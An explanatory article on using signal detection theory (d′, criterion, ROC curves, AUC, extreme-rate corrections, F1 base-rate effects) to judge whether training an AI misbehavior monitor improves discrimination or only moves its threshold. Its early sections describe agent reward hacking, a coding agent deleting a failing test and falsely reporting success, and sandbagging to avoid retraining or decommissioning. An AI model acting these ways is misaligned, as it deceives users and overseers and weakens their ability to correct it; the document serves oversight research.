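# Does training a monitor to catch misaligned AI behavior improve its discrimination or only move its threshold?

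## Two ways a monitor can catch more after training

In AI safety, a monitor is a person or AI system that reads the record of an AI agent's work and judges whether the agent misbehaved. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, running code or using other tools, and a run is the complete record of its work on one task. Developers can train a monitor by showing people worked examples of misbehavior, rewording an AI monitor's instructions, or adjusting an AI monitor's internal parameters on runs with known answers. If the monitor then catches more misbehavior, it may have become better at telling bad runs from honest ones, or it may just be flagging more runs of every kind. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, gives a way to distinguish these two effects.

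Suppose a hypothetical monitor reviews 200 runs. The agent cheated to raise its score in 100 of them and worked honestly in the other 100. Before training, the monitor flags 60 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones. After training, it flags 80 and 25. It catches a third more cheating runs, but it also wrongly flags 15 more honest ones. The monitor may have become better at telling cheating from honest work, or it may only have become more willing to flag any run.

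Taking those rates as exact, the answer is no, though it takes a little machinery to see why.

### What a monitor looks for

Developers already use monitors on working systems. The UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent reviews another agent's actions and the reasoning text where that agent plans them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic. Probes on the model's internal activations come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, and finally a human response.

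These monitors look for several sorts of misbehavior, and three come up again and again.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a study of AI monitors, defines manipulation by its effect, as any action that raises the visible score without matching real progress. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gives the example of ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their written specifications, so an agent can pass every test only by violating a specification.

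Deception means leading someone to believe something the deceiver has reason to think is false. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes a coding agent whose job was to update a set of software tests. It deleted one failing test, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user "Integration Tests Converted". Zhang found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

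Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) describes a model doing this on dangerous tasks so that its developers will not retrain or decommission it. For instance, a model that can find the security hole in a test program might report that it found none.

Honest failures, where the agent does poorly or misreports its success by mistake, make the monitor's job hard. An agent that deletes a test may be covering something up or just cleaning up clumsily, and one that gives a wrong answer on a dangerous task may be sandbagging or may not know the answer. *Hacking or Just Failing?* has its monitor judge separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it manipulated the visible score, and flags a run only for manipulation. Even so, a monitor will mistake some honest runs for bad ones and miss some bad runs that look innocent.

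### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes

Every verdict falls into one of four boxes. A monitor that flags a misaligned run scores a hit, and one that passes it commits a miss. If it flags an honest run, that is a false alarm. If it lets the honest run through, that is a correct pass, which psychologists call a correct rejection. The invented monitor's results look like this:

| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor passes the run |
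|---|---|---|
| Misaligned run | Hit: 60 before training, 80 after | Miss: 40 before, 20 after |
| Honest run | False alarm: 10 before, 25 after | Correct pass: 90 before, 75 after |

The hit rate, H, is the share of misaligned runs that the monitor flags. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true positive rate. The false-alarm rate, F, also called the false positive rate, is the share of honest runs that the monitor flags. These two rates summarize the whole table because every misaligned run is either a hit or a miss, and every honest run is either a false alarm or a correct pass.

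A hit rate alone is nearly worthless as evidence of skill. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates this with a memory test. Someone studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and claims to remember every one. The 100% score is consistent with a superb memory, but the person may also be an amnesic who says yes to everything. To tell which, the test has to include faces that were not studied, just as a monitor's test has to include honest runs.

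### Two curves and a line

The theory began with the problem of a radar operator who sees a blip on a noisy screen and must decide whether it is a plane. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) worked out the best method for deciding whether a varying voltage is noise alone or a signal plus noise. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green at the University of Michigan then turned the mathematics into a psychophysical theory of how people detect faint sights and sounds.

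In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy introduces the model with the example of a foggy street at night. You hear something like footsteps, catch a trace of perfume, and half see an outline. Your brain combines these clues into a single number, the strength of the evidence that somebody is coming. The number tends to be larger when somebody is there. But it varies from night to night because the fog changes and neural signals are noisy, so an empty street sometimes produces more evidence than an occupied one.

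A monitor reading a run is in a similar position. Its clues might include an edit to a test file, a claim of success that the log does not support, or a line of reasoning about what the grader checks, and together they give stronger or weaker evidence of misbehavior. Many AI monitors report the strength of that evidence. In *Back to Basics* (2026), for example, the monitor gives each run a suspicion score, and the run goes to a human supervisor only if the score exceeds a threshold. A human reviewer who answers yes or no doesn't report how strong the evidence seemed. Signal detection theory treats both cases the same way, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* with examples from psychology. A clinician can read a child's score off a checklist for attention deficit disorder, while only the juror knows how guilty a defendant seems to them.

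Each run falls somewhere on a horizontal axis, with weak evidence of misalignment on the left and strong evidence on the right. The honest runs form a bell curve toward the left, since most look fairly innocent and a few look very suspicious. The misaligned runs form another bell curve further to the right. In the simplest version of the model, the two curves have the same width. Real monitors can violate this assumption, and then the formulas below need adjusting. The curves overlap in the middle, and this overlap causes all the monitor's mistakes.

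The monitor's threshold is a vertical line through this picture, and the monitor flags everything to the right of it. The hit rate is the portion of the misaligned curve to the right of the line, and the false-alarm rate is the portion of the honest curve to the right of it.

Sliding the line to the left raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because more of both curves then lies to its right. Sliding it to the right lowers both rates. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the curves must overlap less for a monitor to get more hits and fewer false alarms together. This happens when the curves move apart or become narrower.

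d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures the overlap by the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the curves coincide and the monitor cannot tell misaligned runs from honest ones. Larger values mean better discrimination. Psychologists usually call this quality sensitivity, but in medicine that word means the hit rate.

The criterion, c, is the line's position relative to the midpoint between the two peaks, also measured in standard deviations. A monitor that flags sparingly has its line to the right of the midpoint and a positive c, while one that flags readily has its line to the left and a negative c.

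Both come straight from the hit and false-alarm rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point with a share p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The invented monitor shows why the formulas work. Before training, it flags 10% of honest runs. The top 10% of a bell curve begins 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so the line is 1.28 to the right of the honest peak. The monitor also flags 60% of misaligned runs, which puts the line 0.25 standard deviations to the left of the misaligned peak. The peaks are therefore 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 apart. The midpoint between them is 0.77 from the honest peak, so c, the distance from the midpoint to the line, is 1.28 − 0.77 = 0.51.

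After training, the same calculation gives a d′ of 1.52 and a c of −0.08. The curves have not moved. The threshold has moved from well right of the midpoint to slightly left of it, and this shift accounts for all 20 extra hits.

Compare a monitor that starts from the same place and goes to 80 hits with the false alarms still at 10:

| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
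| Before training | 80 − 20 = 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| After training that moved the threshold | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| After training that improved discrimination | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Both trained monitors catch 80 of the 100 cheating runs, so they would look identical in a report that gave only hit rates. But the peaks moved apart by more than half a standard deviation for one monitor and not at all for the other.

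In the last row, c has also fallen, from 0.51 to 0.22, even though the monitor is exactly as likely as before to flag an honest run. This is because c is measured from the midpoint between the two peaks, which moves right when the misaligned curve does. Landy measures from the honest peak instead (in his terms, the mean of the noise), which would give a criterion of 1.28 both times. So a lower c does not show that a monitor failed to learn, and learning should be judged by the change in d′.

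Overall accuracy can change when only the threshold moves. The monitor whose threshold moved gets 150 of 200 verdicts right before training and 155 after, and a reader could easily mistake the rise from 75% to 77.5% for a modest improvement in discrimination. Wixted gives a starker example from a memory test. One participant recognizes 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones, while another recognizes 98% and wrongly claims to know 50%. Both have a d′ of 2.0 and differ only in how readily they say yes, but the first scores 84% correct and the second 74%, which makes the first participant's memory look better.

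### Every threshold at once

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates describes a monitor at one threshold. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the monitor's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. If the monitor has no discrimination, the curve is a straight diagonal line between those corners. Better monitors have curves that bend toward the top left corner, where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero.

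Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, explain movement on this plot with an example from food tasting. A judge trying to pick out very slightly rancid samples gets 68% hits and 30% false alarms. If the experimenter makes the judge more willing to report rancidity, both rates rise and the judge's point moves up along the same curve. If the food is a little more rancid, the judge might get 80% hits with the same 30% false alarms, which puts the point on another curve that bows out further.

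The two-curve model predicts the whole ROC curve from a single d′. For the invented monitor before training, and for the one that really did improve, it gives these hit rates:

| False-alarm rate allowed | Hit rate at d′ = 1.53 | Hit rate at d′ = 2.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 42% |
| 5% | 46% | 68% |
| 10% | 60% | 80% |
| 25% | 81% | 93% |
| 50% | 94% | 98% |

The middle column shows that the untrained monitor could already match the result of the training that only moved the threshold. At a 25% false alarm rate, it would have caught 81% of the cheating runs, one percentage point more than the trained monitor did.

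The area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers) summarizes the curve in one number that does not depend on the threshold. It ranges from 0.5 for a monitor that cannot discriminate to 1 for a perfect one. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen misaligned run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run.

Landy sketches why this equality holds by cutting the area under the curve into thin horizontal strips. Each strip's height is the small share of misaligned runs with evidence at one level. Its length, from the curve to the right-hand edge of the plot, is one minus the false-alarm rate at that level, which is the share of honest runs with less evidence. Height times length is therefore the chance of drawing a misaligned run at that level together with an honest run that has less evidence. Adding up the strips covers every such pair.

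If the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, the AUC is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of d′/√2. The invented monitor has an AUC of 0.86 both before and after training. Its 100 cheating and 100 honest runs make 10,000 possible pairs, and it would rank about 8,600 of them correctly in either case. The monitor that improved reaches an AUC of 0.93.

### A threshold costs nothing to move

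A monitor can be made more suspicious without training. If an AI monitor gives a suspicion score, its operator can change the threshold. For a person, an instruction is often enough. Landy notes that experimenters can get observers to adopt a stricter or looser criterion by asking for one or by changing the rewards. When the rewards or the frequency of signals change, people typically shift their criterion in the right direction but not as far as they should.

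To discriminate better, the monitor has to pick up clues it used to miss or stop reacting to clues that mean nothing. For example, it might learn that a deleted test is weak evidence on its own but strong evidence alongside a claim that every test was converted. This requires finding runs that teach the monitor such distinctions, labeling them correctly, and checking that it applies what it learned to new runs.

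People outside AI have long mistaken one of these changes for the other. Stanislaw and Todorov report that hypnosis sometimes helps people recall more but also makes them "remember" more things that never happened, so the extra recall might only reflect a greater willingness to report doubtful memories. Instructions to juries about reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion has drifted, although tired eyes are the natural guess. Remedies designed for a drifting criterion would fail if tired eyes were the cause.

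It also affects how to interpret a monitor that flags nothing. Anthropic reported in the system card for Mythos 5.1, the safety document released with the model, that its monitoring found no instances of sandbagging. This result is reassuring to the extent that the monitors would have flagged sandbagging if it had occurred. A monitor with a very high threshold or poor discrimination can miss sandbagging and produce the same result.

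If a missed cheat does far more damage than a wasted investigation, the lower threshold, with its 80 and 25, may well be better than 60 and 10, depending also on how common cheating is. But the developer could have lowered the threshold without the training.

The difference is easy to see when the number of false alarms is capped in advance because human reviewers have limited time. *Back to Basics* defines a good monitor as one that catches as many malicious runs as possible while keeping its false-positive rate under a set limit. If that limit is 10%, the monitor that learned to discriminate keeps its 80% hit rate. The monitor whose hit rate rose from 60% to 80% while its false-positive rate rose from 10% to 25% now exceeds the limit, so the developer has to raise its threshold again, and its hit rate drops back to 59%.

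## Computing discrimination and criterion from a monitor's verdicts

For a monitor that only answers yes or no, the calculation runs from counts to rates, from rates to z-values, and from z-values to d′ and c. The function that converts a rate to a z-value is NORM.S.INV in Excel, qnorm in R and norminv in MATLAB. For the invented monitor, the steps give:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
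| Misaligned runs flagged | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Honest runs flagged | 10 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| z(H) | 0.2533 | 0.8416 |
| z(F) | −1.2816 | −0.6745 |
| d′ | 0.2533 + 1.2816 = 1.53 | 0.8416 + 0.6745 = 1.52 |
| c | −½(0.2533 − 1.2816) = 0.51 | −½(0.8416 − 0.6745) = −0.08 |

Values of c are comparable across papers only if the papers use the same sign convention. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors omit the minus sign, which makes a monitor that flags readily seem to flag reluctantly. Wixted omits it in his tables, where a participant with 98% hits and 40% false alarms has a c of +0.90. A negative d′ means that the monitor flagged honest runs more often than misaligned ones. This can happen by chance in a small test, but it can also mean that someone swapped the labels.

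### When a rate reaches 0% or 100%

If the monitor flags all 100 misaligned runs, its hit rate is 1 and the conversion to z-values fails. No point on a bell curve has the whole area to its left, so z(1) is infinite, and so is d′. A false-alarm rate of zero causes the same problem because z(0) is negative infinity.

A perfect score on a finite test rarely means perfect discrimination. Someone who recognizes 25 studied faces out of 25 would probably miss at least one if there were many more, so, as Wixted argues, their true hit rate is probably below 100%, though also above 24 in 25. The usual remedy is to nudge the rates inward. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total:

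H = (hits + 0.5) / (misaligned runs + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (honest runs + 1)

With 100 hits and 10 false alarms, H becomes 100.5/101, or 0.995, and F becomes 10.5/101, or 0.104. The z-values are 2.58 and −1.26, so d′ is 3.84.

*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) compared the log-linear rule with another common rule by simulating thousands of experiments with a known true d′. The other rule replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate, and leaves all other rates unchanged. Both rules gave biased estimates. With a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave 3.12 on average and the log-linear rule 2.98. The errors were larger when the threshold was extreme. For an observer with a true d′ of 1 who said yes to 95% of the noise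 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average of only 0.56. The log-linear rule was usually less biased, and its average estimate was always too low, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction.

Researchers who use the log-linear rule should apply it to every rate, before and after training, whether or not any of them is extreme. For the invented monitor it hardly matters, since d′ goes from 1.53 and 1.52 to 1.51 and 1.50. Near the ceiling it matters a great deal. Here is a monitor that flags every misaligned run and 10% of honest ones, in tests of three sizes:

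| Runs of each kind | d′ with the 1/(2N) rule | d′ with the log-linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.24 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 3.86 | 3.84 |
| 1,000 | 4.57 | 4.57 |

The choice of rule makes little difference here, but the size of the test changes d′ by more than one standard deviation even though the percentages are identical. When the monitor misses nothing, d′ depends mostly on how many misaligned runs the test includes. A single run also changes d′ far more when the hit rate is near 100%. On the 100-run test, going from 60 hits to 61 adds 0.03 to the corrected d′, while going from 99 to 100 adds 0.41.

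Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, call corrections for scores of 0% or 100% arbitrary, and statisticians have not settled on one. *Estimating sensitivity and bias in a yes/no task* compares several by their mean square error and prefers two, the 1/N and the adaptive log-linear transformations. If a study's result depends on which correction it uses, its test is too easy. Wixted similarly argues that when many participants in a memory experiment score 0% or 100%, the researcher should fix the procedure and use the correction only for the few who still do.

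Pooling the counts of several reviewers also removes extreme rates, but Stanislaw and Todorov recommend it only when the reviewers have similar discrimination and criteria. For example, two reviewers might each have a d′ of about 1.5, one with 60% hits and 10% false alarms and the other with 94% and 50%. Their pooled rates are 77% and 30%, which give a d′ of 1.26, lower than either reviewer's own.

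### From ratings to an ROC curve

Yes/no verdicts give one point on the ROC curve. Ratings give several, because the researcher can decide afterwards which ratings count as a flag. Stanislaw and Todorov work through an example with an invented rater who judges 50 trials with a signal and 25 without, on a scale from 1 (very certain there was no signal) to 6 (very certain there was one). For a monitor, these would be 50 misaligned runs and 25 honest ones.

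First count every rating of 2 or more as a flag, then every rating of 3 or more, and so on. Each cut acts as a threshold and yields its own hit rate and false-alarm rate:

| Ratings that count as a flag | Misaligned runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 50 | 17 | 100% | 68% | 1.86 |
| 3 to 6 | 46 | 11 | 92% | 44% | 1.56 |
| 4 to 6 | 38 | 10 | 76% | 40% | 0.96 |
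| 5 and 6 | 30 | 7 | 60% | 28% | 0.84 |
| 6 only | 18 | 0 | 36% | 0% | 1.70 |

A rating scale therefore gives one fewer ROC point than it has ratings, so a six-point scale gives five. For the first and last rows, Stanislaw and Todorov used the 1/(2N) rule to get a finite d′. Hautus prefers to merge neighboring ratings until no rate is 0 or 1, so that the estimate uses only rates the rater produced.

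Joining the five points and the two corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of 0.80. This usually underestimates the area because the straight lines run below the curved ROC, and the underestimate is larger when there are fewer ratings. The smooth curve that Stanislaw and Todorov fitted to the same points has an area of 0.82.

The last column of the table should look odd, because d′ falls by more than half and then doubles as the cut moves, even though the rater and the judgments stay the same.

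### An AUC by hand

With finer scores, we can compute the AUC by counting correctly ranked pairs, without drawing the curve. For example, a monitor scoring suspicion out of 10 might give five misaligned runs 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3, and five honest runs 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1. Each pairing of a misaligned run with an honest one counts as 1 if the misaligned run scores higher and ½ if they tie.

| Misaligned run's score | Honest runs it beats | Ties | Points |
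|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

The total is 20 points from 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.80.

Now suppose the operator flags every run with a score of 6 or more, and training only adds one point to every score. Hits rise from three in five to four in five, and false alarms from one in five to two in five. The comparison between any two runs doesn't change, so the AUC stays at 0.80.

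This only works if the shift doesn't push scores past the end of the scale. If training added three points on a scale that stops at 10, the two most suspicious misaligned runs and the honest run that used to score 7 would all score 10. Two correct rankings would become ties, and the AUC would drop to 0.76, even though the monitor's grasp of the evidence hadn't changed.

### When the curves have different widths

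The assumption that the two curves are equally wide may well be false. Some agents cheat blatantly and others leave almost no trace, so evidence from misaligned runs could easily vary more than evidence from honest ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal widths in all three language models tested, though it measured the models' confidence in their own factual answers, not their work as monitors.

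Suppose that the invented monitor's misaligned curve is one and a half times as wide as its honest curve, and that the monitor still starts with 60% hits and 10% false alarms. Moving only the threshold gives:

| F | H | z(F) | z(H) | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | −2.33 | −0.44 | 1.88 | 1.30 |
| 10% | 60% | −1.28 | 0.25 | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| 25% | 74% | −0.67 | 0.66 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
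| 50% | 87% | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.30 |

The curves never move, but d′ ranges from 1.88 to 1.11. A researcher using d′ would therefore conclude that the monitor's discrimination had improved if training only made it more reluctant to flag, or had worsened if training only made it readier to flag.

When the threshold moves by one standard deviation of the honest curve, z(F) changes by 1. The same distance is only two-thirds of a standard deviation on the wider misaligned curve, so z(H) changes by 0.67. A plot of z(H) against z(F), which psychologists call the z-ROC, is therefore a straight line. Its slope, s, is the honest standard deviation divided by the misaligned one, so a slope of 1 means the curves are equally wide. Cacioli reports slopes from 0.52 to 0.84.

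One hit rate and one false-alarm rate cannot give the slope, because a line of any slope can pass through a single point. Two rates are too few to estimate three unknowns (the distance between the peaks, the ratio of the widths and the position of the threshold). A yes/no test before training and another after it give two points, but the line through them gives the slope only if training left the curves unchanged, which is what the study is meant to test.

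Once a rating scale has supplied the slope, d_a can replace d′. It is the distance between the peaks divided by a kind of average of the two widths, the root mean square of the standard deviations:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s·z(F)]

For the second row of the table, s is 0.667. The square root is 1.177 and the bracketed term is 0.253 + 0.667 × 1.282, or 1.108, so d_a is 1.30. The other rows give the same d_a. When s is 1, the formula reduces to d′. Printed versions of this formula, like those for c, need care. Cacioli defines s in the same way but multiplies z(H) by it, which would be correct only if s were the inverse ratio.

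The earlier conclusion that training only moved the invented monitor's threshold depended on the two curves being equally wide, which cannot be tested with yes/no verdicts. If the misaligned curve is one and a half times as wide as the honest one both before and after training, d_a rises from 1.30 to 1.52 as the rates go to 80% and 25%, so training would have improved the monitor's discrimination.

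Ordinary regression on the z-values is not enough to find the slope, because it assumes that only one of the two variables contains error, and hit rates and false-alarm rates both do. For the six-point rater, Stanislaw and Todorov got a slope of 0.99 from ordinary regression, which suggests equal widths, and 1.28 from ROCFIT, a program written for rating data. They attribute the swings in that rater's d′ to unequal widths. Chance must have contributed too, because a slope of 1.28 implies that d′ falls steadily from about 1.65 to 0.94 as the cut gets stricter, but the strictest cut gave 1.70. With only 25 honest trials, changing a few ratings can produce a jump that large.

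### Indices that claim to need no assumptions

Some researchers avoid the bell curves by using an index that needs only one pair of rates and supposedly makes no assumptions. The simplest is a one-point AUC, which is the area under the straight lines joining the monitor's single ROC point to the lower-left and upper-right corners of the plot. It equals ½[H + (1 − F)]. Software that computes AUC returns this number when given yes/no verdicts coded as 1 and 0.

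Before training, the invented monitor flags the misaligned run and passes the honest one in 60 × 90 = 5,400 of the 10,000 possible pairs of one misaligned and one honest run. In another 4,200 pairs it gives both runs the same verdict, and these count half. The one-point AUC is therefore 0.75, well below the 0.86 that the two-curve model gives for the whole curve. After training, the one-point AUC is 0.775. With equal numbers of misaligned and honest runs, the one-point AUC equals overall accuracy.

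A′ ("A-prime") is a more elaborate attempt, which the psychologists Pollack and Norman proposed in 1964. An ROC curve that passes through a known point and bends the usual way has to include some parts of the plot and avoid others, while a remaining region could fall on either side. A′ takes the area that must lie under the curve and adds half of the uncertain region. When H is at least as large as F, the formula is:

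A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

Both indices can be tested on the invented monitor as it was before training, with equally wide curves and a d′ of 1.53, by moving its threshold and nothing else:

| F | H | One-point AUC | A′ | Area under the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 25% | 81% | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 94% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

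A′ does much better than the one-point AUC at moderate thresholds, but it drops at a strict threshold, where a monitor with few human reviewers would have to operate.

Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, explain why neither index is free of assumptions. Any index stays constant along some set of points on the ROC plot, and those points imply particular shapes for the distributions of evidence. The one-point AUC stays constant only if the hit and false-alarm rates rise by equal amounts, which requires flat (rectangular) distributions instead of bell curves. A′ fits logistic distributions, which resemble bell curves, when discrimination is poor, and rectangular ones when it is good. Its inventors derived it without mentioning distributions, so many users assumed it didn't depend on them. Macmillan and Creelman sampled 28 papers that applied A′ or a companion bias measure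 to data, and 25 gave freedom from such assumptions as the reason for using it.

Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, simulated memory experiments to measure how often this leads to false findings. Each experiment compared two conditions with identical discrimination but different thresholds, and they ran 10,000 experiments for each of 1,476 combinations of settings. With a sound index, the statistical test should find a difference in about 5% of experiments, which is its allowed error rate. When the distributions were bell curves, the rate was far higher for A′ and for H − F, which is the one-point AUC on another scale. It was also far higher for d′ when the curves had unequal widths. In that case, with 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, tests using d′ found a nonexistent difference in 98% to 100% of experiments.

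Collecting more data made these errors more frequent, since small distortions are easier to detect in a large study. d′ worked properly when the curves were equally wide, and H − F did when the distributions were rectangular. With d_a, using a slope estimated from ratings, the error rate stayed near 5% under bell curves of equal or unequal width. However, Levi and colleagues averaged each simulated participant's slope over the two conditions. That is reasonable when only the threshold can differ, but training may also change the widths of the curves, so a training study should estimate the slope separately before and after training.

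### What to compute

An evaluation based on yes/no verdicts should report the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, then d′ and c with the log-linear correction. These verdicts aren't enough to estimate the slope of the zROC, so the evaluation should also report the change in discrimination as d_a under several plausible slopes. The table shows this change, calculated from uncorrected rates, for the two kinds of training from the first section. Both start from 60% hits and 10% false alarms.

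| Assumed slope | Change in d_a when rates go to 80% and 25% | Change in d_a when rates go to 80% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.36 | +0.74 |
| 0.8 | +0.11 | +0.65 |
| 1 | −0.02 | +0.59 |
| 1.25 | −0.15 | +0.52 |

A rise in hits with no rise in false alarms counts as better discrimination whatever slope is assumed. When both rates rise, the answer can depend on the assumed slope, in which case the data don't settle the question. It is better to ask reviewers for a rating from the start. Another option is to show them a misaligned run and an honest run together and ask which is which. The share of correct answers then measures discrimination directly, although Landy notes that people often favor one of the two positions.

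When a monitor gives coarse scores, on a scale with perhaps four to ten levels, researchers should publish the number of misaligned and honest runs at each level so that others can rebuild the ROC curve. They should fit the z-ROC with a program made for rating data and report the slope along with d_a or the area under the fitted curve. Levi and colleagues required at least three usable ROC points in each condition. It also helps to check whether scores have piled up at one end of the scale after training.

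When a monitor gives continuous scores, it is better to compute the AUC from the raw scores by counting pairs than to bin the scores first, because binning discards information and can distort d_a. When Cacioli sorted one model's scores into bins of equal width, d_a ranged from 1.68 to 2.15. With equal numbers of scores in each bin, it ranged from 1.45 to 1.59. The AUC was stable under both schemes. Because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, it is best reported with the hit rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.

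## What the numbers in published monitor evaluations can show

Researchers who evaluate AI monitors usually report accuracy, F1, AUC or some other summary, often only one of them, and rarely report d′ or c. Such a number is good evidence that training improved discrimination only if moving the threshold alone doesn't change it. It should also stay the same when the base rate (the share of all runs that are misaligned) changes, because studies seldom have the same proportions of misaligned and honest runs.

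### Eight measures applied to one monitor

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are misaligned. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate, so it is low if either of them is low. Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the hit rate and the correct-pass rate, 1 − F. G-mean² is the product of those same two rates.

The other three measures, including AUC, come from the ROC curve. Partial AUC is the area under the curve between a false-alarm rate of zero and some maximum, such as 10%. Dividing that area by the maximum gives the average hit rate over that range. The hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the height of the curve at that rate.

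Here are all eight for the invented monitor before training (60% hits, 10% false alarms), after training that only moved its threshold (80% hits, 25% false alarms), and after training that improved its discrimination (80% hits, 10% false alarms).

| Measure | Before training | Threshold moved | Discrimination improved | Changes with the threshold? | Changes with the base rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
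| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.89 | Yes | Yes |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.85 | Yes | No |
| g-mean² | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.72 | Yes | No |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.93 | No | No |
| Partial AUC, up to 10% false alarms | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.64 | No | No |
| Hit rate at 5% false alarms | 46% | 45% | 68% | No | No |

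Accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and g-mean² all rise when only the threshold moves, so reporting any one of them would make the training look beneficial even though d′ does not change. Precision falls, which could make the same training look harmful.

The last three rows come from the two-curve model with equal widths. The one-point AUC is balanced accuracy, so it changes with the threshold.

Now suppose only 5% of the runs are misaligned, so the test has 100 misaligned runs and 1,900 honest ones. The monitor's hit and false-alarm rates are the same as before.

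| Measure | Half of runs misaligned: before, then threshold moved | 5% of runs misaligned: before, then threshold moved |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75, then 0.775 | 0.89, then 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.86, then 0.76 | 0.24, then 0.14 |
| F1 | 0.71, then 0.78 | 0.34, then 0.24 |

F1 rises by 0.07 on the balanced test and falls by 0.10 on the test with few misaligned runs, although training changed the monitor in the same way in both cases. Accuracy also moves in opposite directions on the two tests. On the test with few misaligned runs, a monitor that never flags anything would be 95% accurate, which is better than the monitor before or after training.

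### Why OpenAI's researchers rejected F1

The base-rate problem matters most when researchers compare agents that misbehave at different rates. Guan, Wang and colleagues had to make such comparisons in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025 and which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They wanted to measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behavior from what the agent writes and does. They focused mainly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, an agent that reasons in French isn't monitorable by a monitor that can't read French.

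They built three kinds of evaluation:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the agent's prompt and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the agent. For example, the researchers add a hint that a professor favors answer D, then compare how often the agent picks D with and without it.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few known routes to the right answer. One physics question about the speed of a muon has three, including the Lorentz factor. If the agent gets the answer right, the monitor should find one of these routes in its reasoning.
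- Outcome-property evaluations use tasks where the result shows what the agent did. If a coding task is impossible and the agent still passes every test, it must have subverted the tests.

With π for the base rate, F1 is:

F1 = 2πH / [π(1 + H) + (1 − π)F]

*CoT monitorability*, a blog post by yongzx, uses this formula to explain why F1 depends on how often an agent cheats. If a monitor catches 99% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs for each of two agents, its F1 is 0.99 on an agent that cheats 90% of the time and 0.66 on one that cheats 1% of the time. The agent that cheats less therefore looks harder to monitor, even though the monitor has the same error rates on both agents and its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

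A useless monitor can also get a high F1. If 90% of runs are misaligned, a monitor that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.95. Its g-mean² is zero because it never passes an honest run.

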